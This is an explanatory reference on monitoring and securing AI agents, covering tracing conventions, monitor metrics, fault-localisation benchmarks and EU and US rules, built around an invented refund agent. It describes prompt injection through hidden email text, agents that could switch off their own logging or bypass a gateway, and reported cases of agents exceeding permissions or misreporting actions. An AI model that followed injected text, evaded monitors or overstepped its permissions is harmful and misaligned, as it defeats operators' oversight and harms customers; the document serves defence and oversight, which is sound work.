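# Observability and security for AI agents: how ready are the tools, the standards and the organisations?

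## What do observability and security mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, towards a goal that someone has set. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a customer database, a payment service or an email account. The model only takes in and produces text, so a program around it turns some of that output into calls to the tools and feeds the results back, and the model then picks the next step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence by the US standards institute, uses much the same definition and limits its scope to agents that can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself. The limit makes sense because an agent's error can go beyond the bad text a chatbot might produce and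 result in, for example, a mistaken payment.

Observability is the degree to which people can work out what a system did, and why, from the records it leaves. Security means controlling what each person or program may do, and detecting when one exceeds those limits. Engineers have had tools for both in conventional software for years. Organisations now let agents change data and spend money with little human review, and it is unclear whether the same tools are adequate for this.

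### A refund agent

Take a retailer whose agent handles refund requests. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes a reply. Its instructions include the shop's policy: one refund per order, within 30 days of delivery, never for more than the customer paid. (The retailer is invented, and so are its numbers below.)

When an agent handles a customer's email about a £40 lamp that arrived broken, the software around it emits records called telemetry. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, defines the standard terms, which predate agents. A trace is the record of one whole run, here from the arrival of the email to the sending of the reply. A span is one timed step in that run, such as the model call that interprets the email or the tool call that issues the refund. It has a name, a start time, a duration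 and details like the order number. A log is a timestamped message ("refund accepted, order 4471, £40.00") that need not belong to any particular request. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as refunds per hour.

A four-step trace is short, since a typical run in the test systems of *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) produced from tens to a few hundred spans. Existing conventions, as summarised in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as its own span.

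A monitor is anything that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert or blocks an action. It can be a rule that holds every refund above £200, a classifier that scores each request for signs of fraud, a second language model that compares each finished trace with the policy, or a clerk who checks twenty cases a day.

### Why agents are harder to watch

In a conventional refund program, every request goes through the same checks in an order the developer set in advance, so a trace that departs from that order is evidence of a fault. The agent has no fixed path. It may handle one email by looking up the order and paying the refund, and the next by searching three orders, rereading the policy and starting a second agent to draft the reply. Both runs may be good, and there is no list of correct traces to compare them with.

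The same email also won't reliably produce the same run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives three reasons: randomness in the model, differences in its context, and changes in the environment. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured the effect in a setting close to the refund agent's, a simulated web shop whose agents handle cancellations, returns and exchanges. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded in 79% of runs, but it succeeded on all four attempts at only 58% of the tasks. Some of that variation comes from the simulated customer, another language model whose wording could also change between attempts, and newer models may well do better. Still, an engineer who reruns a troublesome email may see the agent handle it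 correctly, which leaves the record of the original run as the only evidence of the problem.

An agent's wrong action can look exactly like a right one. If an agent sends £40 to the wrong customer, the payment service returns its normal success code, because the payment went through. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples. A medical scheduling agent is instructed to keep a patient's appointment until a new one is certain, but it cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can still return success. An expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally.

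A complaint from August 2026 is similar. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports one passenger's account that the airline's AI agent told her it had cancelled her outbound flight and kept her return. The refund record she posted listed both flights. The airline could have found the mismatch in its own systems, but it was apparently the passenger who found it.

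Cao and colleagues had a model check each successful run, in the web shop and in a simulated airline, against the written policy, the retrieved data and the agent's own statements. The share with at least one violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 as an airline agent. A dashboard of success rates would not have shown these violations. The judge was also GPT-5, though a manual check of 150 of its judgements upheld 89% of them. The count gives a misquoted rule the same weight as a forbidden refund, so the figures show how often violations occurred but not how much harm they would have done.

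Faults can also surface many steps after they begin. For example, an outdated memory entry can enter a run at step 3 and cause a failure at step 18 (*Towards an Agent Operating System*, 2026).

The refund agent, for example, might pick up an old price at the order lookup and use it only when it issues the refund. The error would then appear in the refund span, although the fault is in the lookup span.

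### Where observability and security meet

Observability means being able to find out what happened and why, and security means determining who may do what and who is abusing that access. Suppose the agent refunds £400 on the £40 lamp. The model may have misread the amount, or the order database may have returned the price of a different item. A thief may have stolen the agent's credentials and issued the refund without using the model. Or the customer may have typed an instruction to refund ten times the price, in white text at the bottom of the email.

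In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mentions phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Whichever of these happened, the payment log shows only that the refund agent used a valid permission to refund £400. To tell whether the cause was a bug or an attack, an engineer and a security analyst need the same trace, including the email and the model's output. The agencies describe a similar case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

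Existing tools tend to capture only part of what an agent does. *AgentSight* (2025) describes application tracing as capturing what happens inside the agent's software but missing actions outside that process. System-level security tools capture those actions but lack the context to tell a benign task from a malicious one.

An out-of-scope action is an action outside the task or permissions the operator intended, whatever its cause. The term is useful because the cause is often unknown at first. NIST similarly allows for different causes: hostile inputs, backdoors planted in a model, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. The last of these seems to fit a case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August, after ABC News reported it. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer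 from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse. Digital Today also relays an anecdote from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, about a customer service agent that approved refunds against policy.

The standard security precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The retailer could build the refund tool so that it accepts only the order in the open case, caps the amount at the price paid and pays only the original card. The £400 refund would then fail, whatever caused the agent to attempt it, and the trace would record an error for someone to investigate. The cap would not stop the agent from wrongly refunding £40 for a lamp that arrived intact.

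### Putting numbers on a monitor

Say the agent handles 10,000 requests in a month and 50 of them end in a refund that the policy forbids. A monitor reads some of the runs and flags suspicious ones.

| Measure | Definition | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agents, or of their activity, that the organisation records and examines | 8,000 of 10,000 runs: 80% |
| Recall | Share of harmful events that the monitor flags | 32 of the 40 bad refunds in those runs: 80% |
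| False-positive rate | Share of harmless events that the monitor flags | 159 of 7,960 harmless runs: 2% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are about real harm | 32 of 191 alerts: 17% |
| Time to detect | Time from an unauthorised action to the moment someone responsible learns of it | Refund on Monday at 10:00, analyst reads the alert on Wednesday at 10:00: 48 hours |

The recall figure overstates the share of bad refunds that the monitor caught. It leaves out another ten in the 2,000 runs that the monitor never read, so the monitor caught 32 of 50, or 64%. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, about five alerts in six are false, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by roughly 200 to one. At ten minutes an alert, a clerk would spend almost 32 hours a month checking alerts, mostly about customers who did nothing wrong.

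Time to detect ends when a responsible person knows about the fault, so an alert that reaches an inbox at 10:01 on Monday does not end it until that person reads the alert. In 48 hours the agent handles about 670 more requests, and if the fault is in its instructions, it may repeat the mistake in many of them.

### Watching first or restricting first

Under a monitoring-first approach, the retailer gives the agent broad permissions and relies mainly on detection and response to keep harm small. The agent may refund any order to any card, and the retailer relies on the monitor and the clerk to catch mistakes. The opposite approach restricts the agent in advance, with the cap, the fixed card and perhaps a human signature for refunds above £100. A retailer can combine the two, but people disagree about which it should rely on more. The six agencies favour restriction and advise against ever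 granting agents broad or unrestricted access.

Honeycomb, which sells observability software, uses "monitoring-first" differently in its post *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026). There the term describes teams that organise their work around alerts for failures they predicted, rather than recording enough context to ask new questions afterwards. A team could be monitoring-first in that sense and still give its agents very little autonomy.

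Detection helps a good deal more when an agent's actions can be reversed. Wang and colleagues tested this by running 32 small workflows, such as order processing, three times each and planting a bad decision in 72 of the 96 runs. Every order update left a permanent audit record, so an agent could correct an order but couldn't erase the record of having changed the wrong one. Repairing runs only after they had finished and failed raised the share with the right final result from 25% to 99%, but the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%. Interrupting runs as soon as a monitor spotted an anomaly raised that share to 87.5%. In the remaining failures, a harmful action had already become irreversible by the next check. The monitor caught all 72 faults without a false alarm, but it is unlikely to do as well on real traffic, because the researchers had planted the faults themselves.

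### Five tests of maturity

"Ready for production" can mean many things, so this reference defines it by the five tests below. No standards body has issued these tests. They build on one another to some extent, because an organisation can't measure the time to detect for an agent whose activity it hasn't recorded.

1. Are the agents known and recorded? The retailer should be able to list every agent it runs and produce a trace of each run. An agent that runs without the knowledge of those responsible for security is a shadow agent. One that the marketing staff set up to hand out goodwill credits would count, and its coverage would probably be nil.
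2. Can someone find the fault in the record? Starting from the £400 refund, an engineer should be able to get back to the misread amount, the wrong database entry or the hidden instruction. A trace that contains only "refund accepted" and a set of timings fails this test.
3. Does detection beat harm? The time to detect matters only in comparison with the time the harm takes. In the sample log that Wang and colleagues print for a refund system, two-thirds of a second separates the planning of the task from the response to the refund call. A monitor that blocks the call can win that race. A clerk cannot, though a clerk may still be in time to stop the next hundred refunds.
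4. Can someone act, and do they? A named person needs the authority and the means to stop the agent or withdraw its access, at weekends too, and has to use them when the alert comes.
5. Have outsiders checked? Much of the evidence on agent monitoring comes from companies that sell it or that build the agents. If the retailer's supplier measured that 80% recall on test cases of its own choosing, the figure deserves less trust than the same 80% from an auditor who picked the cases.

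## What do today's tools record, and can a fault be found in the record?

When the refund agent pays back £400 for a £40 lamp, the engineer who investigates needs a trace that includes the amount. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI leave the amount out unless the retailer has chosen to record it.

The conventions are an agreed vocabulary. They fix the names of spans and of the details, or attributes, that each span carries. Without them, two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, as Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic.)

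### How a run becomes a trace

Developers add software called instrumentation, which emits a span at each step. For OpenAI's Python library, this takes one line of code, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry. An agent like the retailer's needs three kinds of span.

An `invoke_agent` span covers the whole task. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it includes the agent's name, ID and version where these exist, and an ID for the conversation.

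Each call to the model gets its own span, usually named `chat`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires the span to record the type of operation and the provider's name. It also recommends recording the exact model that generated the response, settings such as temperature, the number of input and output tokens (word fragments), and the reason the model stopped.

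An `execute_tool` span covers each tool call, with the tool's name, an ID for the call and an error type if the call failed.

Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are optional ("Opt-In") attributes, because they may contain personal data and can be very large.

Here is the trace of the £400 refund, with invented timings and token counts.

| Span | In the record by default | In the record only if the retailer opts in |
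|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | Agent's name and version; 7.4 s; no error | The customer's email |
| `chat` | Model; 1,650 tokens in, 38 out; stopped to call a tool; 1.8 s | The refund policy, the email, the model's request to look up order 4471 |
| `execute_tool look_up_order` | Tool's name; 0.2 s; no error | The order number, and the item and price that came back |
| `chat` | Model; 1,790 tokens in, 45 out; stopped to call a tool; 1.6 s | The model's request to refund £400 |
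| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Tool's name; 0.6 s; no error | Order 4471, £400.00, "refund accepted" |
| `chat` | Model; 1,880 tokens in, 120 out; stopped to call a tool; 2.7 s | The draft reply |
| `execute_tool send_reply` | Tool's name; 0.3 s; no error | The address and the text sent |

The middle column helps explain why an agent is slow. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds over a simple question, and span durations would show whether the model, a slow tool or repeated retries took up the time. But nothing in that column distinguishes a £400 refund from a £40 one. On default settings, the refund agent therefore fails the second of the five tests, which is whether someone can find the fault in the record.

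If the items in the right-hand column are recorded, the engineer can narrow down the causes. If the order lookup returned £400, the database is at fault. If it returned £40, the model changed the amount, and the engineer should check the email for a hidden instruction. A thief who used the agent's stolen credentials directly would leave no agent trace, and the refund would appear only in the payment service's records.

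Even the full trace has gaps. The spans don't expose a model's private reasoning, as Boyu Wang notes, so the engineer may learn that the model turned 40 into 400 but not why. The refund tool's code may call other services, and the trace omits those calls unless someone has instrumented them too. The trace's only evidence that the lamp arrived broken is the customer's claim.

### Keeping the text without exposing it

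A retailer that wants the data in the right-hand column has to decide where to store the text of customers' emails. OpenTelemetry gives three options: record no text, attach the text to the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It suggests attaching text to spans where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, for example before an agent goes live. It recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data.

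Greptime explains that anyone who can open a trace can read text attached to its spans, whereas storing the text separately allows it to have its own permissions and deletion dates. It says most teams end up with separate storage in production, but it gives no figures, and its own database is one of the stores it suggests.

OpenTelemetry's page has only a "TODO" where it should give a common way to record a reference to separately stored content. Each organisation therefore has to devise its own link from the span to the email, and another vendor's trace viewer may not be able to follow that link.

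The recorded text may also be incomplete, because the conventions let instrumentation shorten long messages. If an attacker hides an instruction at the bottom of a long email, a length limit could cut it from the trace, and an engineer would not find it there even though the model had read it.

Operators who sample their traces, usually to save money, keep only a share of them and can lose the whole record of a run. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that are important for deciding, when a span starts, whether to keep it. For a tool call, the only one listed is the type of operation. For a model call, the list also includes the provider, the model and the server's address and port. None of these would make a sampler more likely to keep the trace of a £400 refund than of a £40 one. Under the conventions, instrumentation that supports a hook for uploading text should run it whether or not the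 sampler keeps the span, which partly remedies the problem.

### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry set up its generative-AI group in April 2024. In May 2026 the conventions were still marked "Development", so attribute names and structures might change, and Greptime found no public timetable for a stable version. In June the project moved the conventions out of its main set into their own repository so that they could develop at their own pace. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at the old address, confirms the move and that nobody maintains the old page any more. When Boyu Wang checked on 21 August, the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release.

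That has probably not changed since. OpenTelemetry announced version 1 of several other components in the autumn, but the list of blog posts beside its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), dated 12 November, includes no such announcement for the generative-AI conventions. A small first release could still have gone out without a post.

Changes to the conventions mostly mean more maintenance for users, with some risk of missed alerts. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how a trace stores the conversation. Version 1.41 required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name. If the retailer has an alert that looks for refund spans under their old name, it may match nothing after an upgrade. The retailer may not notice, because the alert is also silent when there is nothing to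 report.

OpenTelemetry has tried to prevent this. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advises makers of existing instrumentation not to change the version of the conventions they emit by default, and to let users opt in to newer ones. As a result, two teams in one company can easily run different versions, and a search across all their agents has to cover both sets of names.

Developers handle the mismatch in different ways. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal in the open-source web publishing project Drupal, would emit the standard names alongside the project's older ones until a later major version. This would duplicate data but keep existing dashboards working. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) recommends translating the different vocabularies in the collector, the program that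 receives telemetry and passes it on.

Products that follow the standard can still use different labels. *AI agent observability*, a guide from Sentry, another monitoring software vendor, labels every model call that developers instrument by hand as `gen_ai.request`. OpenTelemetry's list has separate values such as `chat` and `generate_content`.

In May, Greptime called building on the conventions "a reasonable bet" because the core concepts had settled. Boyu Wang also favours adoption, provided that teams pin the version they use and test what their software emits. Greptime and Wang's company both sell products that work with OpenTelemetry data, so they have a commercial interest in adoption. The advice still seems right for the retailer, because it can rename fields later but can't recreate a run it never recorded.

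### Four places to record from

The trace above comes from the agent's own framework, the software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. An organisation can also record at a network gateway that the traffic passes through, in the machine's operating system, or in the system the agent acts on. The last column of this table is deduced from where each recorder runs, not from tests.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
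|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Model calls, tool calls and their order; the text, if switched on | Code that nobody instrumented; anything done outside the framework | Perhaps, if it can run commands or edit settings on the same machine |
| Network gateway | Models requested and used, tokens, delays, errors, and tool calls sent through it | Planning and tools that run locally; traffic that takes another route | Not easily, but it might go around the gateway |
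| Operating system | Network connections, file access, programs started | The task, the policy and the reason for an action | Only with administrator rights on the machine |
| System acted upon | The change itself, whoever asked for it | The email, the model's output and the other steps of the run | Only if its permissions extend to the log |

Instrumenting the agent framework gives the most detailed record of a run, but OpenTelemetry acknowledges that each new framework takes substantial engineering time to instrument. The project has been testing a team of AI agents that writes the instrumentation. A separate program checks the telemetry that the instrumentation emits, and engineers review the result.

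When an agent runs on a model company's servers, the customer depends on that company for the trace. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting customers export traces of the agents it hosts to their own monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). The feature is still in public beta.

How much a framework's record can be trusted depends on what the agent can do. The refund agent has three narrow tools and cannot reach its own telemetry. A coding agent with a command line might be able to turn off the instrumentation or edit a local log file, either because of an attack or because the logging interfered with its task. Sending each span to another machine as soon as it ends would protect the spans already sent, but a later gap could still mean either a fault or that the agent stopped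 the recording.

A gateway avoids that problem because it runs outside the agent's application. TrueFoundry's gateway records which model answered, how long it took and what it cost, without any work by the team that built the agent. Boyu Wang of TrueFoundry acknowledges that planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application need their own instrumentation. If the retailer's network rules leave a direct route to the model open, an agent or a hurried developer can also bypass the gateway, and those calls go unrecorded.

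Recording in the operating system requires no changes to the agent's code. On Linux, a technology called eBPF runs small programs inside the operating system when an application makes a request to send data, open a file or start another program. Encryption complicates this because a web request is already scrambled when it reaches the network, according to TechTarget's *Zero-code Kubernetes observability with eBPF demo*. OpenTelemetry's tool therefore hooks into the application's encryption library to capture requests before they are scrambled.

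That tool is further along than the conventions. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of the tool on 30 October and called it a stable foundation. It starts with request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services. For the £400 refund, it would record a successful call to the payment service but probably little about why the agent made it.

The payment service has the best evidence of what happened to the money. Its ledger lists the refund whether the agent, a thief or a clerk issued it. The Delta passenger caught the agent's mistake from a record like this.

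The four records are more useful if an engineer can join them, but this often fails when an agent's tools run on another server. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Without extra work, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with no shared identifier. Version 1.39 of the conventions added a way to pass the trace's ID to the server. If both sides support this, Greptime explains, the server's span appears inside the agent's trace.

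The retailer could also store the trace ID with every refund in the ledger. A refund issued by a thief with stolen credentials would then stand out because it would have no matching trace. A careful thief could copy an old ID, so the check should also compare the order and the amount.

### Errors that look like successes

Most dashboards summarise traces as metrics. According to Greptime, the two most used metrics from the conventions are the duration of each operation and the number of tokens it used. Operators usually add an error rate, which counts the spans that carry an error type, but instrumentation sets that type only when an operation ends in an error. The £400 refund took 0.6 seconds, used an ordinary number of tokens and ended without an error, so it doesn't noticeably change any of these figures. Only a metric that measured the refund itself, such as its ratio to the price paid,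 would show the mistake.

The same holds for longer runs. In an example from Sentry, the dashboard shows a request that succeeded in 4.2 seconds, but the agent chose the wrong tool on the third of its five model calls and so summarised outdated information.

Catching this kind of error requires checking the content. In the lamp case, a rule like the price cap would be enough. The rule needs both the amount in the refund call and the price the order lookup returned, so the retailer has to either opt in to recording them or put the check inside the refund tool.

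When a rule can't check a run, an organisation can have a person or a second model grade it. The conventions include an event for attaching the grade to a trace, with a score, a label and an explanation. OpenTelemetry doesn't do the grading, and the score depends on what the grader was asked to look for. Greptime's sample trace, from a customer support agent, has a score of 0.92 with the label "relevant". A reply that wrongly tells the customer to expect £400 would be just as relevant to her request.

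### Finding the faulty step

An engineer who knows that a run went wrong and has the full text of its trace can look for the fault by reading it. The refund agent's seven spans would take a few minutes. Runs with hundreds of spans are too long for that, and several research groups have tested whether language models can find the fault instead.

TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues at the evaluation company Patronus AI published in 2025, used 148 traces, in OpenTelemetry's format, of agents answering research questions or repairing software. Human annotators marked 841 errors and recorded the type of each and the span where it occurred. Models then read the traces and had to identify both the type and the span of each error. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

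Zhang, Yin and colleagues set a narrower task the same year in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the Who&When benchmark. They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

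A better procedure raised the second figure considerably within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) had the model propose a correction to a suspect step and then predict whether the run would have succeeded with it. On Who&When, this method found the decisive step in about 47% of runs from automatically generated systems and 29% of runs from hand-built ones. The lower figure is probably more relevant to companies, because the hand-built systems are probably closer to what they would use.

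All these scores come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they can't settle how well the models of late 2026 would do. Two limits in the design of the tests are likely to matter for longer. Who&When consists entirely of runs already known to have failed, so it doesn't test whether a model can notice a failure among thousands of apparent successes. Both benchmarks also gave the models the text of each run. Traces on OpenTelemetry's default settings would give them only names, timings and token counts, so a company shouldn't expect even these scores from such traces.

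The annotators' definition of a decisive step is also debatable. If the order database returned a wrong price and the model failed to question it, correcting either step would have prevented the £400 refund. Who&When counts the earlier one as decisive. The retailer would probably want to fix both, so an answer that named the later step would be of some use even though it would be marked wrong.

Other researchers have tried to improve the record itself. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes logging three kinds of information together: the agent's operations, the text that goes into and comes out of the model, and the agent's exchanges with outside systems such as databases. It presents this record as a basis for both security monitoring and debugging. Much of the information overlaps with the text that OpenTelemetry makes optional, and someone still has to find the fault in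 the fuller record.

*AgentSight*, the 2025 tool that links an agent's model traffic to its actions in the operating system, addresses a different weakness by recording from outside the agent's own software. In its developers' tests, it slowed the agent by less than 3%. This low overhead is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how many faults an engineer would find with the tool. None of these results, including the perfect detection score in the workflow tests by Wang, Pei and colleagues, comes from an outside team that ran the tool on its own agents, with faults that nobody had planted.

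## What do standards and laws ask for?

OpenTelemetry's conventions let the retailer decide whether a trace includes the amount refunded, and few rules remove that choice. The European Union has the strictest law, but in 2026 it postponed the duties that matter most here. US agencies have published detailed guidance, but it is voluntary and mainly meant for companies that train or test the most capable models. Companies can also adopt several standards, either by choice or because a customer or an insurer insists.

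### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk, so the duties probably don't cover the refund agent, though they would cover an agent with similar tools that ranked job applicants.

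The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.
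- Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
- Articles 14 and 26(2) require competent people with the authority to oversee the system, including a way to stop it.
- Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

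Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or tool results, so a provider could argue that logging names, timings and error codes is enough. That looks weak, since nobody could tell from such a log whether applicants had been ranked fairly. But an auditor who rejected the argument would have to rely on the Article's purpose rather than its wording.

The reporting deadline also does little to ensure that incidents are detected quickly. The 15 days begin only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that takes five months to notice it still has 15 days to report it, and the logs may be gone by the seventh month. Article 72 does oblige providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and a five-month delay might suggest that a provider had not done so.

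An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to systems that count as high-risk, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

Some other duties already apply. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives any organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach that puts people at risk, whether a person or an agent caused it.

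Spain's data-protection agency has received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. The agent found vulnerabilities, logged in, and gained the ability to change personal data and open invoices. These details fit an agent that a criminal was directing just as well as one that went rogue, which is how the article interprets the case. The US agencies' new definitions treat those two cases differently.

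### The United States

Recent US guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, introduced the term. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that it covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI agent" therefore need not be unusually intelligent. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. That would make it harder to match a NIST document to an ISO one.

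NIST began its current work on agents before the change of name. It asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026 and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative doesn't require anything of companies.

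NIST's report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews the same filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. It counts more than 80 substantive comments, many from companies that sell security or monitoring products. The commenters generally saw monitoring as essential but immature. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, described logging standards as underdeveloped, and so did the Partnership on AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which don't sell such software.

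#### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but "may also apply to deployers".

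The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

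The definition of a control incident fills a gap by covering incidents in which the AI system is the source. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST the existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

How the £400 refund is classified depends largely on the word "uninstructed". If the model misread £40 as £400, the refund could be a control incident, because the agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. One refund is unlikely to be "significant", but a thousand might be. If the customer hid an instruction in the email, the agencies treat the refund as instructed, since the instruction came from an adversary. If a thief used the agent's credentials, it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The payment log looks the same in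 all three cases, so the retailer can't classify the refund until it has investigated, and it needs one procedure for the first few hours, whatever the cause.

#### The ten practices

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to apply least privilege, restrict each agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop it quickly. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also agree how to score an incident's severity, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and work with independent auditors. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes.

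Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. According to the National Law Review, operators should define what each agent may do and then monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. These are similar to the separate places where an ordinary company can record activity, with the addition of the agent's reasoning. A laboratory can read its own model's reasoning, but a retailer that rents a model may not have access to it. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Operators should test their monitors by attacking them, and treat the text that a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

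Practices 5 and 6 concern the response. Operators should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are good enough to reconstruct a run, including rejected tool calls, which may be the retailer's only sign that the agent attempted a forbidden refund. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Operators should shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials an agent has obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitor outages and tampering, which is stricter than the usual practice of letting a service run while its dashboard is repaired.

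Practice 7 deals with recovery. Operators should rebuild from verified versions and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. They can replay the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect, because a model trained on its own failures may learn to hide them.

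Under practices 8, 9 and 10, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that near-miss reports need a common format covering the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Without one, a cloud provider in one country would struggle to compare its near-misses with those of a laboratory in another.

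An auditor could check many of these practices by asking for the approved list, the drill records or the result of a shutdown test, but would find it harder to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. The National Law Review summary mentions no minimum recall, log retention period or maximum time to detect.

The practices may still matter in court. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Wallsten and Oh Lam had made a similar prediction in June about NIST standards in general, adding that insurers and federal purchasers tend to adopt them. Both are forecasts, and a retailer could reasonably argue from the practices' stated audience that they were not written for retailers.

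A Senate bill would go further by requiring the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

#### Plans for wider guidance

NIST has plans that would reach more organisations. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a workshop it held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several problems participants raised. Ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss a prompt injection. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Vendors often hold the records investigators need, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notices and commitments to supply evidence.

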